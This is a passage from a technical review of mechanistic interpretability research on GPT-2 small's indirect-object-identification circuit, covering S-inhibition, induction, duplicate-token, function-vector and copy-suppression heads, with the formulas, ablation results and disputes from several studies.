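Mueller and colleagues conclude that heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 fit the position signal best and 8.10 fits the token signal best. This assignment has the lowest combined error, 5.27, of any that gives each head exactly one signal. But swapping 7.9 and 8.10 raises the error only to 5.32, so there is little evidence for choosing 8.10 over 7.9 as the token head. When each is tested alone, 7.9 fits the token signal slightly better.

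The evidence is also much stronger for the position signal than for the token signal. Under the refitted formula, inverting the position signal should lower the logit difference by 4.01. A swap that did nothing would have a squared error of about 16, so an error of 2.45 is a large improvement. Inverting the token signal should lower the logit difference by only 1.54, so a swap that did nothing would have a squared error of about 2.4, plus the ordinary variation between prompts. An error of 2.80 is thus weak evidence that a head carries the token signal, because a head with almost no effect could score about as well.

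The results from *Talking Heads* also count against a clean split between position heads and token heads. Its clearest example of a position signal comes from 8.10, which Mueller and colleagues assign to the token signal. In their table, 8.10 fits position better than 7.9 when each is swapped alone. The simplest reading is that 8.10 carries position information and perhaps token information too. Head 7.3 seems to contribute least by itself. It has the highest position error of the four, and deleting its best-matching term in *Talking Heads* had little effect.

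Mueller and colleagues reduced the error by swapping only part of the heads' output. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the output and then swaps some of the rotated coordinates, here 32 for each signal. The error fell from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for token. The larger gain for the token signal suggests that it shares heads with other information, so swapping whole heads cannot isolate it. Because the method trains on the formula's own predictions, it shows that suitable directions exist, but not that the model uses them as two separate variables.

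These figures may not be the best attainable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition built on the same benchmark, methods that allow nonlinear features were substantially better at locating such variables.

### Tracing the steering from the name movers' side

*Talking Heads* started from what the S-inhibition heads write. Franco and Crovella started from what the name movers read. They split each head's QK circuit with the same decomposition, so that the raw attention score from position i to position j becomes

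Σ_k σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j),

where x_i and x_j are the residual streams at the two positions. Each of the 64 terms is large only if both positions contain the direction it looks for. On 256 IOI prompts, most terms roughly cancelled out, and the researchers kept only the largest positive ones that remained. There were usually 20 or fewer, and often only two or three. They could then measure how much each earlier head had written along those directions.

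Without the filter, which meant counting everything that earlier heads had written into the queries of 9.9 and 10.0, dozens of heads seemed important and the S-inhibition heads did not stand out. With the filter, 8.6 stood out for both name movers, and 7.3 and 7.9 were also visible for 9.9. This agrees with the path patching of 2022, although the method uses a single run of the model and no altered prompts. The result for 7.3 need not conflict with its weak results elsewhere, because a head can write in a direction that a name mover reads and still make little difference when removed, if other heads write in the same direction.

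To test whether these contributions matter, Franco and Crovella subtracted or doubled them. For connections into 10.0 at the final "to", subtracting a contribution generally lowered the logit difference and doubling it raised it, with larger effects for stronger connections. When they altered only the input to the later head, the residual stream barely changed, with a cosine similarity before and after generally above 0.999. They did not try to label the contributions as token or position information, so their work supports the connections between these heads but does not establish what information passes between them.

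Franco and Crovella's full trace, which worked backwards from the three name movers, overlaps only partly with the 2022 circuit. After they filtered the trace to its most frequent connections, 52% of its heads were in the 2022 circuit, and it included 69% of that circuit's heads. One of the additions is head 2.8, which attends to the verb ("gave" in the example) and feeds into S-inhibition head 8.6. This may help explain the S-inhibition heads' attention, which Wang and colleagues said they did not understand. Franco and Crovella also found dense connections across layers 7, 8 and 9, so the four S-inhibition heads probably don't act on the name movers independently.

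*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) repeated this kind of decomposition on 128 IOI prompts and again found that a few terms are enough to rebuild most heads' attention. *Beyond Components* (2025), which analysed heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, found a direction that gives repeated names an attention score 2.31 points lower, on average, than their first mentions. (The match with the coefficient in the 2022 formula is a coincidence.) If the name movers' own weights favour first mentions, part of their avoidance of the second John may not depend on the S-inhibition heads, although avoiding the first John still would.

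Other heads can also steer the name movers. *Talking Heads* lists four outside the circuit, 6.1, 6.2, 6.7 and 8.3, whose weights closely match 9.9's QK circuit. The strongest match is 8.3, which seems to pick out words that would plausibly continue the text. In 84 test pairs, it attended much more to a noun that suited the verb than to one that didn't, for example to "pork" after "I am eating" but not after "I am drinking". Head 8.3 failed the copying test, and deleting its best-matching term changed the inhibition score on IOI prompts by less than 0.01. When the researchers added this term's direction to the residual stream on ordinary text, 9.9's attention to the word that 8.3 had picked out rose slightly on average, but the effect varied between examples.

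## Induction, duplicate-token and previous-token heads

The duplicate-token heads and the induction heads supply the information that the S-inhibition heads read at the second John. The induction heads depend on the previous-token heads. Researchers knew of induction and previous-token heads from other models before 2022, but Wang and colleagues found the induction heads playing an unfamiliar role in this task.

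### How an induction head works

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). The definition leaves the mechanism open because it is much harder to read from the weights in large models with MLPs than in the two-layer models where induction heads were first found.

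Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". An induction head raises the score of "sat" as the next word, and it needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer to do so:

1. At "sat", the previous-token head attends to "cat" and writes to the residual stream that the preceding token was "cat".
2. At the second "cat", the induction head forms a query that matches any position whose preceding token was "cat". The key at "sat" now contains this information, so the head attends there.
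3. The head's OV circuit copies "sat" to the output.

Once the text continues with "sat", the same steps favour "on", then "the", so the two heads can repeat a whole passage.

The matching step has a simple form if we ignore layer norm, MLPs and position vectors. Let e_t be the vector for token t. After the previous-token head has acted, the stream at "sat" is e_sat + W_OV^prev e_cat. The induction head's attention score from the second "cat" to "sat" then includes the term

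e_catᵀ W_QK W_OV^prev e_cat,

where W_QK is the matrix of the induction head's QK circuit. If the product W_QK W_OV^prev gives a high value whenever the same token stands on both sides, the mechanism works for any token. This is why induction heads can continue random sequences, in which no word predicts the next. It also explains why Olsson and colleagues' earlier work found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models.

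Olsson and colleagues suspected that the same mechanism also completes patterns whose parts are similar but not identical. Evidence from HeadVis, a head-inspection tool presented on the Transformer Circuits Thread, supports a version of this idea in which "fuzzy" induction matches features (directions that stand for concepts) instead of exact tokens. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues split the output of attention layers into such features and found hundreds for induction in a two-layer model. One becomes active when "board" should come next because it followed the current token earlier. They also found that some induction heads in GPT-2 small act mainly when a long stretch of text matches, while others need only a short one.

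In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) counted 16 induction heads and 11 previous-token heads in GPT-2 small, compared with four induction heads and two previous-token heads in the IOI circuit.

### From next token to pointer

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John", heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second John to "went", the token after the first John, as the definition of an induction head requires. If they only copied, they would raise the score of "went" as the next word, which would not help the model choose between Mary and John four tokens later. They help with this task because their output also carries the location of the first John. Wang and colleagues call this a pointer because it gives the location of a piece of information rather than the information itself.

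One experiment replaced the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads with outputs from altered prompts. When the altered prompts changed the position signal, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as it did when the S-inhibition heads were patched in the same way. When the altered prompts kept the positions but changed the repeated name, the logit difference changed by less than 8% of the fall from patching the S-inhibition heads.

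The position signal therefore comes almost entirely from these two classes, while the token signal must have another source. The likely source is the second John itself, whose token vector is already in the residual stream at the position the S-inhibition heads read. The experiment swapped both classes together, so it cannot separate the induction heads' contribution from that of the duplicate-token heads.

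How the heads encode the location is less clear. Wang and colleagues proposed that the duplicate-token heads copy the position vector of the first John, which encodes an absolute position. Kissane and colleagues later examined the circuit with their features and found that the signal reaching the name movers depends on where the name stands relative to another token in the sentence. This fits the evidence for order from *Talking Heads*. It also makes "pointer" a loose description, because a relative signal does not single out one position in the text. If the duplicate-token heads do copy an absolute position, something between them and the name movers must turn it into a relative one. The MLPs, which the 2022 study left aside, could do this.

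Wang and colleagues also measured how much each early head contributes by removing a whole class from the circuit and then restoring one head. The complete circuit has a logit difference of 3.10.

| Class | Whole class removed | One head restored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token heads | 1.31 | 4.11: 2.28; 2.2: 1.75 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.60 | 0.1: 1.90; 0.10: 1.66; 3.0: 1.05 |
| Induction heads | 0.97 | 5.5: 2.12; 6.9: 1.46 |

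Removing the previous-token heads hurts performance nearly as much as removing the induction heads, as expected if the induction heads depend on them. Olsson and colleagues also described a form of induction in GPT-2 that works through the induction heads' queries. Wang and colleagues patched that route too and found no significant effect, so in this task the previous-token heads seem to act through the induction heads' keys.

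Duplicate-token heads and induction heads both detect the repeat, but neither class can fully replace the other. Removing either class reduces the circuit's logit difference by more than two thirds.

### Fuzzy heads and opposite effects

The fuzzy heads in the IOI circuit (5.8, 5.9 and 0.10) are called fuzzy because their attention is diffuse. All three act through the S-inhibition heads' keys, so they affect how much those heads attend to the second John. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fuzzy heads amplify the position signal the other heads write, but did not test this.

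A head with fuzzy attention can still contribute a lot. Head 0.10 fails the test on repeated random tokens, which 0.1 and 3.0 pass, but restoring it alone raises the logit difference by 1.06, more than twice the gain from restoring 3.0 (0.45). Selecting duplicate-token heads by this test would therefore keep 3.0 and drop the more important 0.10. The fuzzy induction heads matter less. Wang and colleagues had to remove the negative name movers first to show a clear effect for them. With the negative name movers removed, the logit difference was 4.07. Also removing 5.9 lowered it to 3.33, while removing 5.8 instead lowered it to 3.83.

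The duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 have two opposing effects. They help the model choose Mary through the S-inhibition heads' values, but hinder it through the keys. (The sentence in the 2022 paper that reports the reversal mentions the values, but the experiment it describes patches the keys.) The two heads may supply useful information at the second John while making the S-inhibition heads attend to that position less. The phrase "signal that a token is a repeat" describes only the helpful route, and knocking out a whole head measures the net effect of both routes.

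### The dispute over head 3.0

Balogh questions whether head 3.0 of GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues labelled a duplicate-token head, belongs in that class. Balogh calls it L3H0 (layer 3, head 0).

Balogh was looking for heads that behave like a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that tests whether an item belongs to a set. A Bloom filter never misses an item that is in the set but sometimes accepts one that isn't, and it makes this mistake more often as the set grows. With n items stored in m bits using k hash functions, the false-positive rate is roughly

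p ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

An attention head that reliably attended to earlier copies of a token, but occasionally responded to a new token as if it were a repeat, would behave similarly. Heads 0.1, 0.5, 1.11 and 3.0 stood out on sentences such as "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine". Head 3.0 placed 0.277 of its attention on the earlier copy, compared with 0.005 on a random earlier position when nothing was repeated.

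In Balogh's original experiment, head 3.0 also followed the Bloom filter formula closely. But the sequences with more distinct tokens were also longer, so either factor could have produced the curve. The control fixed every sequence at 200 tokens, filled unused positions with padding and varied only the number of distinct tokens. Balogh then presented new tokens and counted how often each head's attention exceeded 0.1, which should not happen in a head that responds only to repeated tokens.

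| Distinct tokens | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.11 | 3.0 | Control heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 62.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 180 | 4.0% | 0.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Head 3.0 gave a false positive for every new token, even when the sequence contained only five distinct tokens. Balogh concluded that the head attends to earlier text in general and reclassified it as a prefix-attention head.

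The control rules out 3.0 as a Bloom filter, but it does not show that the head is unaffected by repetition. The control heads that behaved the same way as 3.0 include 5.5 and 6.9, two of the circuit's induction heads, which are highly selective when a repeat is present. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with no match still has to attend somewhere. If it attends to earlier text by default, it can fail this test and still attend selectively to the earlier copy whenever there is one.

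Other results in the same paper suggest that 3.0 does so. On 761 Wikipedia passages, its attention from repeated tokens to their first occurrence was 15.4 times its attention in the non-repeated case, while the control heads averaged 0.6 times. Balogh attributes the high figure to broad attention, but broad attention alone should give a ratio near one. When Balogh replaced a repeated word with less and less similar words, 3.0's attention to the original word fell to noise level.

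Wang and colleagues placed head 3.0 among the top three of 144 heads for attention to duplicates, while Balogh places it 50th and does not explain the difference. Both rank 0.1 near the top. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so the circuit needs a head that finds the earlier copy, and what the head does when no copy exists matters less. The label "duplicate-token head" is therefore defensible for 3.0 within the task, but it is doubtful as a description of the head on all text, and certainly weaker than for 0.1.

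The head may also matter little. When Balogh mean-ablated it, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) changed by no more than 0.5%.

### Token induction and concept induction

The standard definition of induction involves single tokens, but words often consist of several. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) searched Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b for heads that copy whole words.

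Their test uses words such as "waxwing", which a model may split into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt contains a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens followed by "w". A corrupted version replaces everything in the first half with other random tokens. Feucht and colleagues took one head's output at the last random token before the final "w", inserted it into the corrupted prompt, and measured the probability of "ax" one position later. Over a set C of 1,024 names and other multi-token items, with c₂ as the second token of item c,

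concept copying score = (1/|C|) Σ_c [P(c₂ | output inserted) − P(c₂ | corrupted prompt)].

A head that passes on only the next token would help with "w" but not with "ax". The token copying score replaces the word with random tokens and measures the probability of the very next one.

The two scores picked out largely different heads. Across all heads, the scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in the other three models. When "windowpane" was the next word to copy, token induction heads attended to its first piece, "window", while concept induction heads attended to the last piece, "ane", where models tend to store the meaning of the whole word.

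In Llama-2-7b, however, attention and copying scores correlated at only 0.63 for token induction and 0.44 for concept induction, so attention accounts for about 40% and 19% of the variation in copying scores. Prefix matching and copying are thus partly independent, so a researcher who measures only attention will sometimes mislabel a head. Single heads also have small effects. The top concept induction head in Llama-2-7b, 14.1, raised the probability of the second token by only 0.0011, which was about ten times the next head's score.

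Removing many heads at once gave clearer results. Feucht and colleagues gave the models a numbered list of ten words and a second list to complete, which repeated the words, translated them, or gave synonyms or antonyms. In Llama-2-7b, mean-ablating the concept induction heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but not verbatim copying. Ablating the token induction heads damaged the copying of random tokens but not the tasks about meaning. Neither ablation affected the copying of ordinary English words, presumably because either kind of head can do it.

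When Feucht and colleagues ablated 32 token induction heads, models asked to copy text began to paraphrase it. Llama-2-7b changed "in many cases" to "many times", and Llama-3-8b rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. They compare this to deep dyslexia, in which a patient may read "canary" aloud as "parrot".

The division is less clear in other models. Ablating concept induction heads in OLMo-2-7b also harmed the copying of random tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, ablating token induction heads also harmed performance on translation, synonym and antonym tasks, which Feucht and colleagues could not fully explain. They suggest that the two kinds of induction may be partly fused in Pythia because it was trained on far less text. Some heads also perform both functions. Head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b has the third-highest token copying score but also attends strongly to the ends of words.

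Feucht and colleagues did not test GPT-2 small, so their results do not show which kind of induction its heads 5.5 and 6.9 perform. The IOI prompts could not separate the two kinds either, because Wang and colleagues chose single-token names, places and objects.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

A few-shot prompt contains several examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, for the model to continue. Olsson and colleagues hypothesised that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from its context, including from examples like these. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified another group of heads, whose output carries a compact representation of the task. If researchers insert that output into a new context, the model performs the task there without examples.

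Function-vector heads can look like induction heads. In GPT-J, the most influential ones attended mainly to the answers in the few-shot examples, as induction heads might. But several of them did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens, so anyone classifying them only by their attention on few-shot prompts would have misclassified them.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two groups in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2 small. They gave each head an induction score on repeated random tokens, which covers prefix matching but not copying. To score a head a for function vectors, they shuffled the answers in a few-shot prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced the head's output with its average ā over intact prompts and measured how far the model recovered:

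S_FV = f(shuffled prompt, a := ā)[y] − f(shuffled prompt)[y],

where f(…)[y] is the model's output for the correct answer y.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven of the twelve models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. In GPT-2 small the top 2% is only about three heads, so an empty overlap there would be weak evidence that the two kinds of head are distinct. The scores were still related, since in most models function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high for function vectors.

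The overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads affected ablation results. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. But when they spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models above one billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two groups mattered about equally.

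Olsson and colleagues had instead measured learning from context by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap was smaller in larger models. So the 2025 results mostly correct the claim about few-shot tasks, and induction heads still matter for predicting long texts.

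As a group, function-vector heads also carry different information from concept induction heads. Feucht and colleagues showed this in Llama-2-7b by moving head outputs between translation prompts. Inserting the output of concept induction heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one made the model output the Chinese translation of the Spanish word. Inserting the output of function-vector heads changed the language of the answer but not the word being translated. However, in each of the two Llama models, one head had both the highest concept copying score and the highest function-vector score, so the distinction can fail for the top-scoring head.

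The way seven Pythia models developed during training suggests one reason for the overlap. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended as function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function-vector head to an induction head. They suggest that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps a model learn the function-vector mechanism, though they did not test this by preventing induction heads from forming.

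Yin and Steinhardt's alternative explanation is that the changing heads come to perform both functions, and their induction scores fall because their attention has to serve more purposes. They think this is less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does substantial damage. But those heads do little induction by the end of training, so the result doesn't rule out that other heads perform both functions.

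## Negative heads and copy suppression

Most of the IOI circuit helps the model reach the right answer, but heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers, make that answer less likely. They attend to names, to Mary more than to John, and lower the score of the name they attend to. They do this very consistently, with a sign-reversed copy score of 98%. It isn't obvious why training would produce such heads.

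Wang and colleagues speculated that negative heads help the model "hedge". In training, a model's penalty on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the one the model ranks higher is right nine times in ten. Giving that token a probability of 99% produces an average penalty of 0.47, while giving it 90% produces 0.33, because confident mistakes are penalised so heavily. A head that lowers the top token's score could therefore reduce the average penalty. On IOI prompts, though, it can only do harm, because Mary is always the right answer. If hedging is the explanation, the benefit must come from other text, which Wang and colleagues did not examine.

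### What head 10.7 does on ordinary text

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open imitation of the web pages GPT-2 learned from. They concluded that its main role is copy suppression, which has three steps. In "All's fair in love and war", the steps take place at "and":

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a token that has already appeared in the text, here "love".
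2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes to the output in the direction that lowers the score of "love".

Without the copy suppression head, the model completes the proverb as "All's fair in love and love". The head makes the model less likely to repeat "love", so "war" becomes its top prediction. The head also makes the model less likely to repeat "Adobe" after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", where the next word was "passwords".

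Copy suppression also explains what head 10.7 does on IOI prompts. The name movers predict Mary, so the head attends to Mary and lowers that name's logit, without separately identifying the indirect object. When McDougall and colleagues split the head's attention score into contributions from earlier components, name movers 9.6 and 9.9 contributed most to its preference for Mary over the first John. Knocking out the name movers therefore leaves the negative heads less to suppress, which they estimate explains 39% of the model's compensation for the loss.

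To see how typical this behaviour is, they mean-ablated the head's effect on the output and sampled from the 5% of predictions where the loss rose most. That 5% accounts for half of the head's total benefit. All three steps were present in 80% of the sample. The researchers counted the steps as present if a token from the text was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before the head acted, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most. They read the predictions before the head with the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by W_U as if that layer were the last.

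Most of the head's benefit comes from its direct effect. Removing the direct effect raised the average loss by 0.0102 from a baseline of about 3.03, while removing all the head's effects through later components raised it by 0.0016. McDougall and colleagues therefore concentrated on the direct effect.

### The evidence in the weights

They next checked whether the head's weights would produce this behaviour for any token. To represent each token without its context, they used the first MLP's output for that token alone, written MLP₀(W_E), where W_E is the matrix that turns tokens into vectors. Later parts of GPT-2 small seem to rely on this output more than on the original vector from W_E. Deleting the original vector just after the first MLP slightly lowered the model's loss, from 3.047 to 3.044.

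For the OV circuit, the relevant matrix is

W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E).

The head's full OV matrix has a row and a column for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Column i lists what the head adds to each token's logit when it attends to token i, so the diagonal entry is its effect on token i itself. This entry is among the ten most negative in its column for 84.70% of tokens, and in the lowest 5% for 98.86%. On real text, when the head placed more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of cases. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "that" and "the".

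The QK circuit has a similar matrix,

W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E).

In this matrix, each row stands for a token the model is about to predict and each column for a token earlier in the text. A large entry means the head attends strongly to the earlier token when the model makes that prediction. In 95.72% of rows, the largest entry is on the diagonal, so the head attends most to an earlier copy of the predicted token.

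This result might only show that the head matches the current token with earlier copies of it, as a duplicate-token head does. The two are hard to distinguish because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into scores. McDougall and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing W_U on the query side with MLP₀(W_E), which represents the current token instead of the predicted one. The diagonal then stood out much less. Head 3.0, by contrast, matched the current token better than the predicted one. This is some evidence from the weights for its duplicate-token label, which Balogh disputes.

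### How much of the head this explains

Head 10.7 could still do other things that these tests don't measure. McDougall and colleagues therefore designed an ablation that deletes everything the head does except copy suppression, and measured how much of its effect survived. Write r_S = A_S W_OV x_S for the part of the head's output that comes from attending to an earlier token S. The ablation makes two changes:

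- It keeps r_S only when S is among the 5% of earlier tokens that the model currently considers likeliest to come next. It replaces the other vectors with their averages.
- It reduces each remaining r_S to the part that lowers the score of S itself, min(0, r_S · u_S) u_S, where u_S is a vector of length one in the direction of S's column of W_U.

In the proverb, this leaves the push against "love" that comes from attending to "love", and little else.

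The researchers compared the model's predictions before and after with the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution π′ is from another, π:

D(π‖π′) = Σ_t π(t) ln(π(t) / π′(t)).

They averaged this over OpenWebText, once for the copy-suppression ablation (D_CSPA) and once for mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect (D_MA). The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

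1 − D_CSPA / D_MA.

The share is 100% if the ablation leaves the predictions unchanged and 0% if it changes them as much as removing the head does. The result was 76.9%, rising to 88.1% in the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most. The table compares the main result with several variants, some of which use a different measure.

| What the ablation keeps of head 10.7 | Measure | Share explained |
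| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the push against the attended token | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Only attention to strongly predicted tokens | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Both restrictions together | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Both restrictions together | Net change in loss | 82% |
| Both restrictions together | Absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Attention recomputed from the predicted token's direction alone | KL divergence | 25% |
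| The same, with similar tokens and a fitted scale and offset for each token | KL divergence | 61% |

Most of the missing 23.1% seems to come from restricting the head's output, which alone loses 18.9 points, while restricting its attention alone loses only 4.8. Part of this loss may be a broader kind of suppression. In 42% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed but not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a close relative, such as a plural, a capitalised form or another form of the same verb. After "private prisons", for example, the head suppressed "prison". The ablation keeps only the suppression of the exact token, so it discards much of the suppression of related tokens. McDougall and colleagues suggest "semantic copy suppression" as a better description. They did not measure how much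 of the 23.1% this broader suppression accounts for, and the rest could include unrelated functions.

The score also barely reflects changes to unlikely tokens, because KL divergence weights each token by its probability. If a head raises the correct token from 0.01% to 0.1%, the loss on that prediction falls by 2.3, but the KL divergence hardly changes. The figure for absolute change in loss, which does count such cases, is only 45%. The net figure is higher because gains and losses on different predictions cancel out. The head made almost as many predictions worse as it made better, although it helped on average.

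A head could score 76.9% without doing copy suppression. Many other heads in the last three layers scored above 50% under these ablations, though none scored as high as head 10.7. A copying head also tends to attend to likely tokens and write along their directions, so this sort of ablation can preserve much of its effect. It is fairer to compare the 76.9% with the other heads' scores than with zero.

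The largest gap in the explanation is why the head attends to the tokens it does. The main ablation keeps the head's real attention weights on likely tokens and discards the rest. It therefore shows that the head attends to tokens the model is predicting, but not that the prediction causes this attention. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only the part of the residual stream that points in the predicted token's direction, the share explained fell to 25%. Adding the directions of similar tokens, and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary, raised it to 61%. On IOI prompts, the part of the name movers' output in Mary's direction mattered slightly less to 10.7's attention than the rest of their output. The researchers don't know what the rest represents, and they say they can't predict exactly when, or how strongly, the head will suppress a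 token.

### One behaviour under two names

Even with these gaps, "copy suppression" describes head 10.7 better than "negative name mover" does. Wang and colleagues observed the head only on IOI prompts, where the tokens that the model copies are names. Their name for it is accurate on those prompts but wrongly suggests that the head specialises in names.

Olsson and colleagues had already found heads on another task that attend as induction heads do but lower the score of the token they attend to. McDougall and colleagues call these anti-induction heads and suspected that they were copy-suppression heads too. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, induction heads predict the next token, so a copy-suppression head should attend to the earlier occurrence of that token and lower its score.

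To test this, they scored heads from several model families on how much each lowers the indirect object's logit on IOI prompts and how much it lowers the correct next token's logit on repeated random tokens. The two scores were strongly correlated among heads where both were positive. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 scored highest on both. This also explains why 10.7 ranks as high as tenth in the model for induction in the attention scores that Yamagiwa and colleagues computed. On repeated sequences, its attention resembles that of an induction head because it attends to the token that induction heads have already predicted.

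The correlation leaves out heads with a negative score on either task, so it doesn't show that the two behaviours always occur in the same head. The later version of *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) includes Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, where some heads suppress copies on ordinary text but do not show anti-induction, or the reverse. "Anti-induction head" and "negative name mover" can refer to the same head, as they do for 10.7, but this has to be checked for each head.

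A negative head can also belong to another class. When McDougall and colleagues measured which heads in GPT-2 small make its predictions less certain, head 10.7 had the largest effect, and 11.10 and 8.10 also stood out. They call all three negative heads, but 8.10 is also an S-inhibition head in the IOI circuit.

### Negative heads that help

The negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the right answer's score, but other models have heads that lower the wrong answer's score. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, traced the IOI circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium and found one active negative mover head, 19.1, which attends only to the second mention of the subject. Like 10.7, it lowers the score of the word it attends to, but here that word is John, so it helps the model predict Mary. Of all the heads, it contributed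 most directly to the logit difference.

The two heads thus have similar OV circuits but attend to different words. To find out why, Merullo and colleagues patched the paths from earlier heads into 19.1's queries. The heads that mattered most were 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, a mostly different set from those that steer GPT-2 medium's ordinary movers. The researchers suggest that GPT-2 medium may be able to steer its positive and negative movers separately, whereas in GPT-2 small both kinds attend to the indirect object.

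A second task showed how much the effect of 19.1 depends on where it attends. The Colored Objects task describes three objects of different colours and asks for the colour of one of them. GPT-2 medium always names one of the three colours but picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. On these prompts, 19.1 puts most of its attention on the first token, a common sign that a head is idle, and typically less than 5% on the relevant colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced it to split its attention equally between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 78.1%, with no new errors. The head's OV circuit can therefore suppress colours as well as names, but the model doesn't direct the head's attention to the wrong ones. The researchers used the correct answer to choose those colours, so the experiment doesn't show that the model already has a signal identifying them.

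Helpful heads of this kind also exist in Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) replaced the output of one head at a time with an average. In each of three models, they picked the head whose replacement hurt IOI performance most. The table compares these heads with the earlier examples.

| Model | Head | Name it lowers | Attention to the second John | Fall in logit difference when replaced |
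| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 10.7, 11.10 | Mostly Mary | – | None: the difference rises |
| GPT-2 medium | 19.1 | John | Nearly all its attention to names | Largest of any head |
| Pythia 160M | 8.9 | John | 0.934 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 410M | 12.12 | John | 0.336 | 1.76 |
| Pythia 1B | 11.0 | John | 0.527 | 1.59 |

(The figures for GPT-2 come from path patching and those for Pythia from replacing the whole head, so their sizes are not comparable.)

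Dahiya and Blondin selected heads for being helpful, so their results don't show whether Pythia also has heads that lower the right answer's score. It does seem to have some, since McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in Pythia models, though it was weaker than in GPT-2. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studies Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It counts a head as copy-suppressing only if the head attends to the answer, lowers the answer's score, and has weights that pass tests of both its OV and QK circuits. GPT-2 medium probably has both helpful and negative heads too. When McDougall and colleagues repeated their QK test on that model, the two heads that stood out most were among the three most negative heads on IOI prompts.

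Head 19.1 and the Pythia heads would be performing copy suppression if they attend to the second John because earlier heads predicted John. They could equally be responding to a signal that John is a repeated name, as name movers do, and would then lower John's score whether or not the model was predicting that name. Neither study tested which explanation is correct. The term "negative head" therefore describes what a head writes, but not whether the head helps or what determines its target.

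### Suppression in larger models

Evidence from larger models is more limited. McDougall and colleagues found heads in the Llama-2 models that suppress copies on ordinary text, most clearly head 26.28 in the 7-billion-parameter model and head 30.24 in the 13-billion-parameter model. These heads had much smaller direct effects than those in small models, perhaps because larger models spread copy suppression over more heads. On IOI prompts, the Llama-2 heads did not divide into positive and negative groups, which the researchers took as a sign that these models solve the task differently.

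Suppressing earlier words can help a model avoid repeating itself when a question has several answers. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied such questions, for example a request for several cities in one country, in models including Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In later layers, attention to answers already given lowered their scores. This resembles copy suppression, but the study found few specialized heads. Most heads contributed moderately to both promoting and suppressing tokens, so a class of negative heads would describe these models poorly.

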